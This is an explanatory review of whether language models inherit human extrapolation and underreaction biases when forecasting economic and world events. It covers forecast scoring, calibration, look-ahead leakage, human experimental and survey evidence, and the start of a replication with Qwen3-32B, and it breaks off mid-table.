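# Do language models inherit human extrapolation biases when they forecast economic and world events?

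## How a language model makes a forecast and how forecasts are scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, using what it learned from a large body of existing text about which pieces tend to follow others. People increasingly ask these models to forecast things like next quarter's inflation, whether a government will fall, or a share's return next month. Human forecasters answering such questions tend to expect recent movements to continue more strongly than the underlying process warrants, which economists call extrapolation bias. In some settings, people make the opposite mistake and adjust their forecasts too little. Since language models learn from what people have written, they may make the same errors.

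That suspicion raises three separate questions. The first is whether models err in the same direction as people, and by similar amounts, when given the same task (resemblance). The second is whether a model has a bias because its human-made training material contains it (inheritance). The third is whether the errors still matter in a system that is accurate overall (importance). A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. A model might give too much weight to the latest few numbers because of the way it processes a long list, and its errors would then look human without coming from human text. Or a model might have a real, inherited bias that makes almost no difference once it can look up a central bank's latest guidance.

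### From training text to a forecast

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes pretraining as training the model to predict what comes next, given the opening segment of a document such as a book. The training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. After trillions of such examples, the model has learned facts, styles of argument and turns of phrase, because these help it predict text.

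After pretraining, a model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it a better one by training it further on example answers, human ratings of its replies, and automatic rewards, such as a point for each correct solution to a mathematics problem.

Either stage of training could plausibly pass on a forecasting bias. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) point out that the pretraining text includes financial journalism, analysts' commentary and investment forums, where writers often assume that recent performance will continue. They add that the people who rate a model's answers may share this assumption and reinforce it. This explanation motivates their work but remains a hypothesis, because their experiments tested a way to correct a finished model rather than where its bias came from.

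In ordinary use, the parameters stay fixed after training, and a user's question changes only the input. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, the software picks one, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The model therefore writes a forecast of "70%" as it writes any other text, rather than reading it off the probabilities it computes along the way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) cites earlier work in which the stated and computed probabilities often differed. Because the software usually picks with some randomness, the same question can produce 60% on one run and 75% on the next.

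### Single numbers, ranges and probabilities

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, posed a question as of 1 July 2026: would the first official estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter exceed the 0.6% that statisticians had first reported for the first quarter? A forecaster could approach that release in any of three ways (the answers here are invented):

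- a single number: growth will be 0.4%;
- a range: growth will lie between 0.0% and 0.8%, with 80% confidence;
- a probability: there is a 25% chance that growth exceeds 0.6%.

All three answers fit one underlying belief, a bell curve centred on 0.4% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A language model's answers may not fit together this way if a user asks for them in separate prompts.

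Each form of forecast exposes different errors. Single numbers are the most convenient for studying extrapolation because a researcher can compare the forecast with the number the data justify. In one test, Gao and colleagues gave a model twelve months of a company's share returns, without the company's name or the dates, and asked for the next month's return. How closely the forecast should follow the latest figure depends on the persistence of the series, which is the share of the current deviation from the average that is likely to remain in the next period. Ranges can be used to detect overprecision, because ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes are too narrow if they consistently contain fewer.

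Forecasters can also assign probabilities to events that have no series of past numbers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a regularly updated test of forecasting ability that includes questions with and without such a series. Its examples include whether core inflation will be above 3% next month and whether a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election. A forecaster can extrapolate from a long statistical record to answer the inflation question, but has to decide which past cases are relevant to the election.

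### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast that comes true scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event fails to happen, the same forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Answering 50% to everything always earns 0.25, which makes that figure a natural mark for an uninformed guess. Researchers average the score over many questions, because one outcome shows very little about the quality of a forecast.

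Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives a forecaster a reason to be honest. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. If the gap were not squared, forecasting 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and claiming certainty would give 0.30, so a forecaster would score best by exaggerating.

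Because squared probabilities are hard to read, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so 100 is perfect foresight and 50 matches a constant answer of 50%. They point out that a forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that does not is on the right side every time but gets an index of just 51, so the index is not the percentage of correct answers.

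Reporting honest probabilities gives a forecaster the best average score in expectation, but it may not give the best chance of winning a contest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 predicting the US politics of 2025, when either side is equally likely to win the presidential election. The forecaster could pick one winner and make every other forecast as if that result were certain. This strategy would fail completely half the time, but otherwise it would probably beat every careful forecaster. A high rank is therefore weak evidence of skill when many questions depend on one event.

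### Calibration and the ability to tell events apart

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as its probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. Calibration is different from the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Nel tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, and the answer to 40% of those questions was yes. Here is how three imaginary forecasters would do on such a set.

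| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 40% on all 300 questions, of which 120 come true | Yes | 0.24 |
| Separates events and is calibrated | 80% on 100 questions, of which 80 come true; 20% on 200, of which 40 come true | Yes | 0.16 |
| Separates events but is overconfident | 99% and 1% on the same two groups | No | 0.20 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless to anyone who wants to know which events to prepare for. The overconfident forecaster has some ability to tell which events will happen, so it beats the base rate even though it overstates its confidence. But anyone who takes its 99% forecasts literally will be almost certain of the wrong outcome one time in five.

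Real models can also have similar accuracy but different calibration. When Wang and colleagues gave models access to search, Claude Opus 5.5 scored within one index point of GPT-6 Astra. The researchers then sorted the forecasts into ten probability bands and measured the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. The gap was 0.110 for Claude and 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra.

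Good overall calibration can also hide extrapolation bias. Suppose a forecaster answers 60% to many questions of the form "will this figure rise next month?", and the figure rises 50% of the time after a recent rise and 70% of the time after a recent fall. If the two groups are the same size, the figure rises 60% of the time overall, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated despite overestimating the chance that a recent rise or fall will continue. To detect this, a researcher has to separate the forecasts made after rises from those made after falls.

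### Bare models, reasoning models and forecasting systems

"The model's forecast" can mean several things. In the simplest case, a user asks a model a question, and it answers using only what it learned in training and what the prompt contains. Researchers often call this zero-shot forecasting.

Some tests include the current market price for the event in the prompt. ForecastBench ran its baseline models on the same questions with and without that price, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the results. Without the price, the models' median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5, barely above the score for always forecasting 50%. With the price, it was 68.1. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9, so most of the apparent skill in the second case came from the traders' forecasts.

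A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It may look for comparable past cases, list considerations on each side and revise a first guess. Across Nel's 300 questions, a version of GPT-5.2 set to reason at length used about 6,900 tokens (pieces of text) per question, while Claude Opus 4.5 used about 750. But reasoning adds no new facts. If a model's training data ends in spring, it may not include the candidates for an autumn election, and longer reasoning can't supply them.

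Forecasting systems close that gap by adding search, data tools, fixed procedures and often several model runs. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model research the question independently, choosing each search based on the results of the last, and each copy produces a probability. A supervising model then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them. An earlier design, in which a model only read and weighed the forecasts, did worse than a simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers.

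The last step is a statistical correction that moves forecasts away from 50%. Alur and colleagues found that their models' forecasts tended to be too close to 50%, so that an event with a true chance of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. A simple version of the correction multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) becomes 69% (2.25 to 1), while a forecast of 50% doesn't change.

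Search improved the forecasts of all eight recent models that Wang and colleagues tested with and without it on 287 questions, raising their Brier Index by 3.4 points on average. The gain correlated much more strongly with the number of pages a model read than with its accuracy without tools, though eight models is a small sample. They also examined representative questions on which search had corrected the forecast. Without tools, the models had extrapolated a trend on these questions, but with search they relied on decisive evidence, such as a central bank's split vote.

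That finding suggests that testing a model on its own may reveal a bias that the same model seldom shows once it has the news in front of it. In a full system, a wrong probability may come from the model, the articles it found, the way the system combined several runs or the final correction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that some systems now roughly match people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most of those are full systems of this kind, so their scores are weak evidence about whether the model inside extrapolates.

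### Look-ahead bias

Look-ahead bias is inflated accuracy in a test on past events. It occurs when the model's training text or search results contain the outcomes. Questions about future events avoid this bias because no document yet records the answers, so Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench entirely from such questions.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline reporting that Kodak's shares had tripled on a loan to make drug ingredients. If a model was trained on text from that period, its training data probably described the loan and the surge in the share price together. If a researcher later shows the model the headline and asks how the shares will move, a correct answer may come only from memory.

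Search engines can also leak outcomes, even when a researcher restricts them to old pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 questions whose answers were already known. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. One such page was a 2016 article on North Korean missiles whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. On a subset of 93 questions, a model that received only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.24, about the same as with no pages. When it received pages that leaked strong hints or the answer, it scored 0.11.

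Even a partial memory of the outcome can distort a test. Suppose a model without any such memory would give a 30% chance to an event that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.49. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score drops to 0.12, which is three quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would bring. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this result and shows why a popular check for memory fails. The check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data end, and treats better scores on the older events as a sign of memory. But four of the five leading models tested in the paper did better on older questions even when every event had resolved after training, because a model's training data are more informative about the world close to the date they end than about the world later on.

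Memory can hide a model's extrapolation bias. A model that has read about a recession can "forecast" the turning point and appear not to follow trends, even if it would have missed the same turn in a year it had not read about. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet, but the outcomes can take months or years to arrive. A quicker method is to generate a series of random numbers by computer and ask the model for the next one, which its training text cannot contain.

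## Extrapolation bias in people: definition, measurement and evidence

Computer-generated series also give the clearest definition of extrapolation bias, because a researcher who writes the rule behind a series knows what the best forecast is. A common choice in experiments is a rule that links each value to the one before:

x(t) = μ + ρx(t−1) + noise

Here x(t) is the value in period t, μ is a constant, and the noise is an unpredictable random shock. Economists call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). ρ (rho) is the persistence of the series. If ρ is 0, each value is drawn independently, so the latest one doesn't help predict the next. If ρ is 1 and μ is 0, the series is a random walk, which has no average to return to, and the best forecast is the latest value.

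Suppose the average is 0, ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 10. The best forecast for the next period is 0.2 × 10 = 2, because four fifths of the deviation will probably disappear. A forecaster who treats the series as if ρ were 0.6 will forecast 6, and the extra 4 is extrapolation bias. After a value of −10, the same forecaster will forecast −6 when the best forecast is −2. Forecasts with this bias are too high after every high value and too low after every low one, so they can still be right on average, which makes the bias different from optimism or pessimism.

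In everyday speech, extrapolating means extending a line, yet the biased forecaster here expects the series to fall from 10 to 6. The mistake is to expect too small a fall. Economists also use the word for a forecaster who projects the latest change forward, with a rule such as

forecast = x(t) + φ[x(t) − x(t−1)]

If the series has just risen from 4 to 10 and φ is 0.5, this rule gives 13. Both habits project recent movements into the future, which is a mistake when the series has low persistence.

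Neither is always a mistake. A forecast of 6 would be right if ρ were 0.6, and too low if ρ were 0.9. Unemployment moves slowly, so a forecast of next month's rate should stay close to this month's, while a forecast of next month's return on a share should give almost no weight to this month's return. So a forecast that follows recent data closely isn't evidence of bias until we know how persistent the data are.

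### Two ways to measure the bias

The most direct measure is perceived persistence. A researcher collects many forecasts and fits a straight line that relates each one to the latest value the forecaster had seen:

forecast of x(t+1) = c + ρₛx(t) + error

The slope ρₛ is the perceived persistence. The forecaster overreacts to the latest value if ρₛ is higher than the true ρ, and underreacts if it is lower. In the example, ρₛ is 0.6 and ρ is 0.2, so the forecaster reacts three times as strongly as they should. The word "perceived" is a little misleading, because ρₛ only summarises how much the forecasts change with the latest value, and the forecaster may never have thought about persistence.

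This measure requires the researcher to know both the true process and what the forecaster had seen. In an experiment that's easy. In the real economy nobody knows the process, and a professional forecasting inflation has also read about wage deals, oil prices and much else. For surveys of professionals, economists therefore use a method from Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, which needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. It relates each forecast error to the forecaster's latest change of mind:

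outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast of the same outcome) + noise

The earlier series with ρ = 0.2 shows why a negative b signals overreaction. When the series is at 0, the forecaster expects it to stay there. If it then rises to 10, the forecaster raises the forecast for the next period from 0 to 6, a revision of +6. The outcome will be 2 on average, so the expected error is 2 − 6 = −4. If the series instead falls to −10, the revision is −6 and the expected error is +4. Upward revisions therefore tend to come before outcomes below the forecast, and downward revisions before outcomes above it, so b is negative.

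Underreaction makes b positive. If ρ were 0.9 and the forecaster raised the forecast only from 0 to 5, the revision would be +5 and the expected error 9 − 5 = +4. A forecaster who used the available information perfectly would have a b of zero, because they could have avoided any error that was predictable from their own revision.

*Overreaction and Working Memory* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) details the method's weaknesses. The size of b depends on earlier forecasts as well as on the bias. The forecaster in the example has an error of −4 for a revision of +6, a ratio of −0.67, but over a long run of the same series b would be about −0.52, because the previous forecast would rarely be exactly 0. Careless slips also push b below zero. If someone types 7 instead of 6, the revision goes up by one and the error goes down by one. When persistence is low, a good forecaster hardly revises,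 which leaves little data for estimating b. The sign of b is therefore more informative than its size.

### Errors that are easy to confuse with extrapolation

Recency weighting means giving the latest observations more influence than earlier ones. This is often correct. In an AR(1) series with a known average, earlier values don't improve the forecast once the latest value is known, so an ideal forecaster ignores them. Recency weighting is an error when someone is estimating a quantity that doesn't change, such as the long-run average of a stable series, because old observations are about as useful as new ones. People can also extrapolate too much without recency weighting. For example, an investor might weight ten years of a fund's returns equally and expect the average to continue, even though it was mostly luck.

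Overprecision concerns the width of a forecast range rather than its centre. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 20, an 80% range around the right forecast of 2 should run from about −24 to 28. A range of −3 to 7 is also centred on 2, so it shows no extrapolation bias, but it will contain the outcome only about 20% of the time. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) treat overreaction to news and overconfidence about uncertainty as separate facts about survey forecasts, though they propose one theory to explain both. The two could be connected because a person who overrates the accuracy of a private tip will also respond to it too strongly.

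Status quo bias is harder to separate from extrapolation, because a forecast of no change can be either one. In the series with ρ = 0.2, someone who forecasts "still 10" has assumed a persistence of 1 and extrapolated far too much. In a series that has gone 100, 110, 120, someone who forecasts "still 120" has extrapolated too little, because the series has been rising by 10 each period. Psychologists call this flattening of a trend "trend damping".

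A forecaster who extends exponential growth in a straight line can greatly underestimate it. If a quantity doubles every period and has just gone from 50 to 100, adding another 50 per period gives 350 after five periods, while continued doubling gives 3,200. The error comes from extrapolating the increase instead of the growth rate. Calling every forecast that follows recent data "extrapolation bias" would group this error with its opposite, overestimating growth.

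### People forecasting artificial series

The cleanest evidence on people comes from an online experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues ran in 2017 and published in 2023 in *Overreaction in Expectations*. They recruited 207 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each person to an AR(1) series with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The average was 0 and the noise had a standard deviation of 20. Participants saw 40 past values, then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds, seeing one new value per round. They knew only that the series was a "stable random process", and they earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

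Forecasts followed the latest value too closely. For the random walk, perceived persistence was about 1, which is correct, but it fell much less than the true persistence did. When the true persistence was 0, making the latest value irrelevant, perceived persistence was still about 0.45. In that condition, a participant would typically forecast about 18 higher after seeing a value of 40 than after seeing a value of 0, although the two forecasts should have been the same.

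Afrouzi and colleagues tested whether participants were making sensible guesses from limited data by fitting a standard statistical model to the same past values. Its forecasts implied a persistence close to the true one, so 40 observations were enough to do much better than the participants did. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 204 MIT undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science. Half were told that the series was a fixed AR(1) process and shown its formula, but not the values of μ and ρ. This made no discernible difference to their errors.

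A natural explanation is that people start from a typical level of persistence, learned from everyday life, and adjust only part of the way to the series in front of them:

perceived persistence = m × true persistence + (1 − m) × typical persistence

With m = 0.5 and a typical persistence of 0.6, people would overreact when the true persistence was 0 but underreact when it was 1, perceiving 0.8. Afrouzi and colleagues didn't find underreaction at high persistence and gave this as one reason to reject the explanation. But that objection depends on the typical value. If people treated a random walk, with a persistence of 1, as typical and m were 0.55, the formula would give a perceived persistence of 0.45 when the true value was 0 and 1 when it was 1, as in the experiment.

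Longer forecasts are a better test. The error caused by a mistaken belief about persistence shrinks as the forecast horizon lengthens. In the example, the biased forecast is 4 too high one period ahead but only 0.8 too high five periods ahead. But when 128 people forecast one and five periods ahead in a second experiment, they overreacted more at the longer horizon. Afrouzi and colleagues propose that people don't bring enough of the past to mind, so the latest value distorts their estimate of the long-run average. Suppose that, after seeing a 10, a forecaster puts the average at 3 but judges the persistence correctly. The forecast is then 4.4 for the next period, which is 2.4 too high, and about 3 for five periods ahead, which is about 3 too high.

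This is one theory among several. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, designed another experiment to compare rival explanations, including misperceived persistence and overconfidence in private information. The evidence for the basic pattern is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. Afrouzi and colleagues found the pattern in every demographic group they examined, and they cite a 2011 study by Reimers and Harvey in which people's forecasts also implied too much persistence when the true persistence was low.

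### Investors, share returns and executives' ranges

People pay little attention to an artificial series, so it matters whether they show the same habit when they forecast something they care about. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compared six sources of data on what American investors expected from the stock market between 1963 and 2011. The sources covered individual investors, consumers, chief financial officers of large companies and writers of investment newsletters.

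Investors expected higher returns after the market had risen. In the Gallup survey of individual investors, a 20% rise in share prices over the past year was associated with an expected return about 1.8 percentage points higher for the coming year. On average across the surveys, the latest quarter's return had ten times the influence of the return four quarters earlier. Once Greenwood and Shleifer had accounted for past returns and the level of share prices, measures of the wider economy such as unemployment and company earnings explained little more of the change in expectations.

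Greenwood and Shleifer converted the Gallup answers into percentage returns. By their estimates, the return investors expected was highest in January 2000, at 14.3%, close to the peak of the dot-com boom, and lowest in February 2009, at 3.9%, close to the bottom of the financial crisis.

When expected returns in the Gallup survey were one percentage point higher, actual returns over the next year, measured relative to safe interest, were about 2 points lower. If the expectations had been accurate, actual returns would have been one point higher. The one-year relationship was weak and could have been chance, although Greenwood and Shleifer could reject the hypothesis that the expectations were accurate. Over three years, returns were about 7.5 points lower and the relationship was statistically much stronger. But the Gallup data cover only about fifteen years, which include five separate three-year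 periods and two great crashes, so we can have little confidence in the exact size of the effect.

Economists have long distrusted surveys like these because people may answer carelessly or misunderstand the question. Greenwood and Shleifer reply that the different surveys mostly moved together and that investors acted on their answers, putting more money into share funds when reported expectations were high. They also note that surveys can be useful for predicting inflation or employment growth. Share returns may be a special case, because buyers who expect a rise push the price up straight away and leave less of a rise for later.

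Da, Huang and Jin (2018), in *Extrapolative Beliefs in the Cross-Section*, studied forecasts of individual shares using data from Forcerank, a website where people competed each week to rank ten shares by how well they expected them to do over the following week. The sample contains 1,396 contests held in 2016 and 2017, with 12,798 entries from 1,045 users. People ranked a share higher if it had recently done well, and a return from four weeks earlier had about 9% as much influence as the latest week's. Bad returns affected rankings for longer than good ones. A share that had done worse than its rivals was still ranked lower twelve weeks later, while the effect of doing better faded after a week or so.

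Financial professionals had a milder form of the same bias. They relied less on past returns overall, and a return took more than two months to lose 90% of its influence, compared with about one month for other users. Only 72 users identified themselves as professionals, so this comparison is less certain than the main result.

The rankings were also wrong in the direction that extrapolation predicts. Within each contest, the fifth of shares that users ranked highest went on to earn about 0.08% a day less than the fifth they ranked lowest. But past returns explained only about 6% of the variation in the rankings, and the part that had nothing to do with past returns was wrong in the same direction. Extrapolation is therefore a real influence on these forecasts but a small part of what went into them. The contests have since served as a human benchmark for a language model, GPT-4o, in Chen,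 Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*

The survey of chief financial officers also asked each executive for a low and a high figure for the market's return over the next year, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would be below the low figure and a one-in-ten chance that it would be above the high one. The actual return should then have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but Ben-David, Graham and Harvey reported in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013) that it did so only 36% of the time. If the ranges were centred correctly and returns followed a bell curve, that rate implies the ranges were a little over a third as wide as they should have been.

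All the executives in a given quarter were forecasting the same market, so a single crash could make hundreds of ranges miss at once. There are therefore far fewer independent tests than answers. Even so, 36% is far below 80%. The result is evidence of overprecision, but on its own it doesn't show whether the executives expected recent returns to continue.

### Why an average forecast can move too little when individuals move too much

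Studies of professional economists seem at first to contradict this evidence. Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied their method to average forecasts from surveys in the United States and other countries and found widespread underreaction. For US inflation, b was about 1.2, so when the average forecast rose by one point, inflation typically ended up about 1.2 points above the new forecast.

Yet an average forecast can underreact even if every forecaster is rational. Suppose growth will turn out one point higher than everyone had expected. Each of many forecasters receives a private hint that is half signal and half noise, so a rational forecaster revises by only half the hint's size. The noise cancels out across the group and the average hint is +1, so the average forecast rises by 0.5. That leaves it 0.5 below the outcome, and b for the average is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. No forecaster has made an avoidable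 mistake, because none could see all the hints, which together were more informative than any one of them.

If every forecaster instead overreacts by half, moving three quarters of the way towards the hint rather than half, individual forecasts overshoot and b for individuals is −0.33. The average of the same forecasts still underreacts, because it rises by 0.75, which is less than 1, so b for the average is +0.33.

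Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found this combination in forecasts of 22 series about a year ahead. The forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Blue Chip survey of financial institutions, each with about 40 forecasters at a time. The value of b was positive for the average forecast in 17 of the 22 series and negative for individual forecasts in 14 of the 22. The researchers estimated that individuals reacted to news about 50% more strongly than they should have, as in the example above.

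| Series | b for the average forecast | b for individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Industrial production growth | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Federal government spending growth | −0.43 | −0.59 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.61 | 0.20 |

*Selected results from Bordalo and colleagues. The federal funds rate comes from the Blue Chip survey, the rest from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.*

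The exceptions are the last two rows, where individuals underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates. The theory that Bordalo and colleagues propose doesn't explain this underreaction, but it does predict that overreaction will be weaker for more persistent series, and they found that it was. Afrouzi and colleagues found the same tendency in analysts' forecasts of companies' sales. Analysts underreacted for most companies, but they overreacted, or came closest to it, where sales were least persistent.

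Careless mistakes can make b negative on their own, so Bordalo and colleagues also compared the error in a forecast for one date with the revision of a forecast for a different date. The result was still negative. Professionals may also not report what they really think. They may make bold forecasts to win a contest, or revise slowly to protect their reputation. This is less of a concern in experiments that pay for accuracy.

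Fuhrer disputes that individual professionals overreact. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, he examined individual answers to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a similar survey by the European Central Bank and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. He concluded that people in all three underreact significantly to new information and that their forecasts appear to stay anchored to a long-run average or another prominent number. One of these surveys is also a main source for Bordalo and colleagues, so the disagreement must come largely from the choice of series and statistical method. For this reason, the laboratory evidence for overreaction is stronger than the survey evidence.

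### Stable and unstable demand

Underreaction also appears in experiments, where the right answer is known. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, asked students to forecast demand for a product that was subject to temporary shocks, which affected demand for one period, and permanent shocks, which changed its level for good. The researchers could make the market stable or unstable by changing the size of each kind of shock.

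The best forecast moves part of the way from the old forecast towards the latest demand:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest demand − old forecast)

The right α depends on W, the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the temporary ones:

α = 2 ÷ (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

If there are no permanent shocks, W and α are both 0, so a forecaster who knows the level of demand should ignore every surprise. If permanent shocks are typically four times as large as temporary ones, W is 16 and α is 0.94, so the forecaster should move the forecast nearly all the way to the latest figure.

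In the stable market, the students overreacted to their latest error, giving it a weight of 0.39 when the right weight was 0. In the unstable market, they underreacted, giving it a weight of 0.70 when the right weight was 0.94. The bias did more harm in the stable market. *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes repeats of both conditions at two universities, with 274 students in total. Their weights were somewhat closer to the right ones but still significantly wrong, in the same directions.

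| Market | Right weight | Original study | University of Texas at Dallas | University of Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Unstable | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Kremer and colleagues attribute this to system neglect, an idea from Massey and Wu (2005). People respond mainly to the signals they see and give too little weight to the system that produced them. They therefore respond in much the same way to every system, so they overreact in stable ones and underreact in changing ones. In three experiments described in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu asked people to judge whether a system had changed. Overreaction was most common when the system was stable and the signals were noisy, and underreaction was most common when the system was unstable and the signals were precise.

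The underreaction in the unstable market looks inconsistent with Afrouzi and colleagues' random walk, where people reacted about as strongly as they should, but the difference may be due to how each study measured reactions. Suppose someone forecasting a random walk moves only 70% of the way from their previous forecast to each new value. Kremer and colleagues' measure would give a weight of 0.70. But because successive values of a random walk are close together, the person's forecasts would still rise and fall almost one for one with the latest value, so perceived persistence would be close to 1. Perceived persistence can therefore fail to detect that people adjust too slowly when a series is highly persistent.

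### Trends and exponential growth

Psychologists have found another kind of underreaction in series with a clear direction. When people forecast the next values of a steadily rising series, their forecasts tend to be below the trend line, and they tend to be above it when the series is falling. Bordalo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data. Interest rates fell over the decades they studied, and professionals adjusted only partly to the decline. Their average forecasts of three-month and ten-year Treasury rates were about half a percentage point too high.

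In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) found that when a trend was shallow or already levelling off, people forecast a steeper continuation than the series justified. Starting from the last value and not moving far enough away from it can't explain this, because it would make forecasts too flat. It could explain why people underestimate trends in other cases. It could also explain overreaction in a series without a trend, where staying too close to a high value means forecasting too high.

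Harvey and Reimers argue instead that people may have adapted to the trends they meet in ordinary life, which seldom continue in a straight line. A new product sells faster each month until most of its likely buyers own one, and a fast-growing town runs out of land. Someone who has seen many such cases has good reason to expect a steep trend to flatten, and perhaps to expect a very shallow one to pick up. People's forecasts also depended on which other series they had seen in the same session, which suggests that some damping comes from the design of experiments. But people who forecast only one series still showed both patterns.

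On this view, an experimenter who draws a straight trend and marks flatter forecasts as errors is penalising a habit that works well elsewhere. That is a good reason not to call trend damping irrational. Damped forecasts are still inaccurate when a trend continues, though, and whether damping helps in a particular field depends on how often trends there flatten. The argument also doesn't extend easily to the overreaction that Afrouzi and colleagues found, because their participants had 40 values of the actual series to learn from and kept making the same mistake as they saw more.

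People's forecasts of exponential growth can be too low by a very large factor. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition. The guesses were far too low, and more so for faster growth. Explaining to people how exponential growth works did not improve their guesses. The adaptation argument partly applies here too, since most exponential growth eventually stops, but it can't justify a low guess about the next few steps of a series that is still doubling.

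### The pattern a model would have to match

People can extrapolate too much or too little, depending on the setting. They follow the latest value much too closely when a series has little persistence, but about as closely as they should when it is a random walk. They overreact to surprises in a stable market and underreact in an unstable one. After high share returns they expect more high returns, but they forecast less change than a steep trend implies and greatly underestimate exponential growth.

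A test on a single kind of series therefore can't establish that a language model forecasts as people do. A model that repeated the latest value would look human on share returns, where people also follow recent figures too closely. But on a series with a persistence of 0, its perceived persistence would be 1, more than twice the 0.45 that Afrouzi and colleagues measured in people. To resemble people, a model would have to adjust its forecasts when the process changes, but by too little, and it would have to underreact in the settings where people do.

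## Tests of language models on bare series of numbers

Language models can continue a series of numbers even though they learn mostly from text. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Gruver and colleagues found in 2023 that general-purpose models could forecast series written out as text about as well as programs built for forecasting. In 2024, Tan and colleagues cast doubt on some related systems when they removed or replaced the language model inside them and found that accuracy stayed the same.

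Accuracy of this kind doesn't rule out extrapolation bias. Many real series have strong patterns, such as sales that peak every December, and a forecaster that picks up the pattern will score well even if it overreacts to random movements. To test for the bias directly, researchers have given models the experiments in which people show it.

### Repeating the experiment on artificial series

Gao and colleagues repeated the online experiment of Afrouzi and colleagues with a language model in place of the human participants. They used Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that anyone can download and modify. They used the same kind of artificial series, but gave the model the 40 past values as numbers rather than as a chart, and asked it to predict how much the series would change over the next one and two periods.

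The researchers measured overreaction with b, which is negative when a forecaster overreacts. It rose steadily from −0.456 when the persistence was 0 to −0.260 for a random walk. Gao and colleagues point out that people also overreact less when a series is more persistent.

That pattern is weaker evidence of resemblance than it seems, because a forecaster who always predicted "no change" would also show it. For such a forecaster, b equals −(1 − ρ)/2, which rises from −0.5 when ρ is 0 to 0 when ρ is 1. The table compares these values with the results for Qwen3-32B. It also compares the variation in the model's forecasts with the variation in the series and in the best possible forecasts.

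| True persistence | b for Qwen3-32B | b for "no change" | Standard deviation of the series | Of the best forecasts | Of Qwen3-32B's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.5 | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.4 | 20 | 4 | 21 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.3 | 22 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.2 | 25 | 15 | 25 |
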